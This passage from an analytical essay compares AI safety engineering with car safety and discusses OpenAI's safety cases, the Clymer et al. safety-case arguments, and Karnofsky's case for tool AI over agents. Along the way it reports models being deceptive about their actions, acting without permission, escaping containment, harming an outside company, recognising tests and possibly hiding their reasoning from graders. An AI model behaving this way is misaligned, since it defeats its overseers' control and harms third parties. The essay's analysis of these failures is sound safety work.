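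OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company found this in internal tests, so the staged process worked as intended in this case.

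The year's events therefore partly support the reply that general systems can be corrected. People noticed the failures, stopped the systems and changed them. But the September escape came after the repairs that followed the July incident, and the July incident harmed an outside company that had not agreed to be part of a test. Correction also depends on people being able to detect a failure and stop the system. Unlike a faulty braking system, which does nothing to hinder a recall, a sufficiently capable agent might make this harder while trying to finish a task.

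Pauses also cost money. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause when it called for common industry standards. Its 30 November proposal would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models crossed each agreed level of capability. Cars are already subject to a similar rule, a federal braking standard that binds every manufacturer, so a careful one doesn't lose sales by meeting it.

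OpenAI suggested defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A braking test has none of these problems, because anyone with a track and a dummy can repeat it. The same article reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

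### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, a method borrowed from older industries, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

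The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical guidelines for developers. They should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. The programs that grade a model's work should not have access to its written reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its plans. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover how models are used inside or outside the company.

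OpenAI's organisational rules are closer to UL 4600. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜 reports that someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also said it would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

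A required dissent is a good idea, because the people who write a safety case usually want to proceed. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model. Auditors are supposed to have enough access to check the argument, and the arrangement's value will depend heavily on their independence. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), safety cases were in use and a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and before release to the public. Mowshowitz wrote of the September proposal that he did not know whether it would be enough, but it would be far better than existing practice if the company carried it out.

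*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already described four kinds of argument that a developer could make for the safety of a general system. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. Inability is the easiest to show and resembles the safety case for a car, which can do little besides drive, but it is also the first argument to fail as models improve. The incidents of 2026 weakened the argument from control, models that can tell when they are being tested weaken the evidence for trustworthiness, and an AI adviser would need its own safety case.

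Anthropic has written that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It thinks a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. That would be a much weaker assurance than the proof for following distances, and its reliability would depend on the estimates behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who study safety assurance, criticise in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) the way alignment researchers have adapted safety cases from industries with long experience of them. An assessor in aviation can compare a new argument with decades of accidents and near misses, while a comparable record for AI agents is only beginning to accumulate.

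### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky hoped to avoid much of this difficulty by building tools, which only report the best option they find, rather than agents, which act on it. Programmers can leave out the action as long as they can separate it from the calculation. Watson, for example, could play a game show or just list its best answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky thought a tool with general intelligence would be extremely useful. People could examine its reasoning and ask it to help with the theory of Friendly AI, which might make the Institute's earlier work unnecessary. He also answered several objections. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it instead of acting by itself. If a tool was used to improve its own design, the process could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce another tool.

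Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. That is a fair reply to the Institute, but it assumes that only a few reckless people would build agents. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects ordinary competition to lead people to build them: "It is not an agent? We can and will make it an agent." People will remove the human from the process once the human only slows it down.

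Language models have followed this path. They began as programs that wrote text for someone to read, which fits Karnofsky's description of a tool quite well. Developers then let them run other software because customers wanted finished work as well as advice. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could run as a tool, but many people did not leave it that way, which supports the objection about competition.

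Pedestrian braking shows that safety can be a reason to build an agent. The S60's red warning light was a tool, since it warned the driver and left the decision to them. Volvo added automatic braking because a driver who has missed the pedestrian may not react in time. When events move faster than people can respond, a tool that waits for approval may be more dangerous than an agent. That argument is much weaker for writing software or running a company's email, where a delay of a few minutes seldom injures anyone. Developers could require human approval for many such actions without losing much, though people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

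### Whether Mobileye's effort is a lower bound

Making AGI safe could take fewer engineers than Mobileye had in 2010, and fewer years, because general models don't have to acquire each safe ability separately, as Mobileye's system did. Better training or a better monitor can make a model safer at many tasks at once. AI can also do some of the safety work. For example, OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own sandboxes and find weaknesses, which would otherwise take many human specialists.

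Mobileye's experience also sets no upper limit on how much work it will take to make a general system safe. The company could rely on a small set of actions, a widely shared idea of careful driving and a product that did not behave differently when tested. Where a general system lacks these conditions, a thousand times as many people running the same kinds of test would not supply them. Researchers would have to find other kinds of evidence, for example by reading a model's goals from its internal workings, and nobody knows whether that will take a few years or several decades.

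One part of car safety does provide a lower bound on the evidence a general system needs. To show by tests alone that failures are rarer than some rate, testers need about three divided by that rate in failure-free trials, whether the system drives a car or runs a company. A general system will usually need more, because success at one type of task may be weak evidence of success at another. This lower bound can't be converted into a number of engineers.

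XiXiDu's suspicion that a small group could not make AGI safe by thinking hard still looks reasonable, but the best support for it now comes from general systems themselves. An OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom said that the environments in which its models train are much harder to secure because thousands of researchers build, change and test them. Containment alone takes a large effort, and by September that effort had not been enough. People could judge progress much better from the number of serious unauthorised actions agents take per million tasks than from staff sizes, if developers published that rate and outsiders checked the counts of both actions and tasks.
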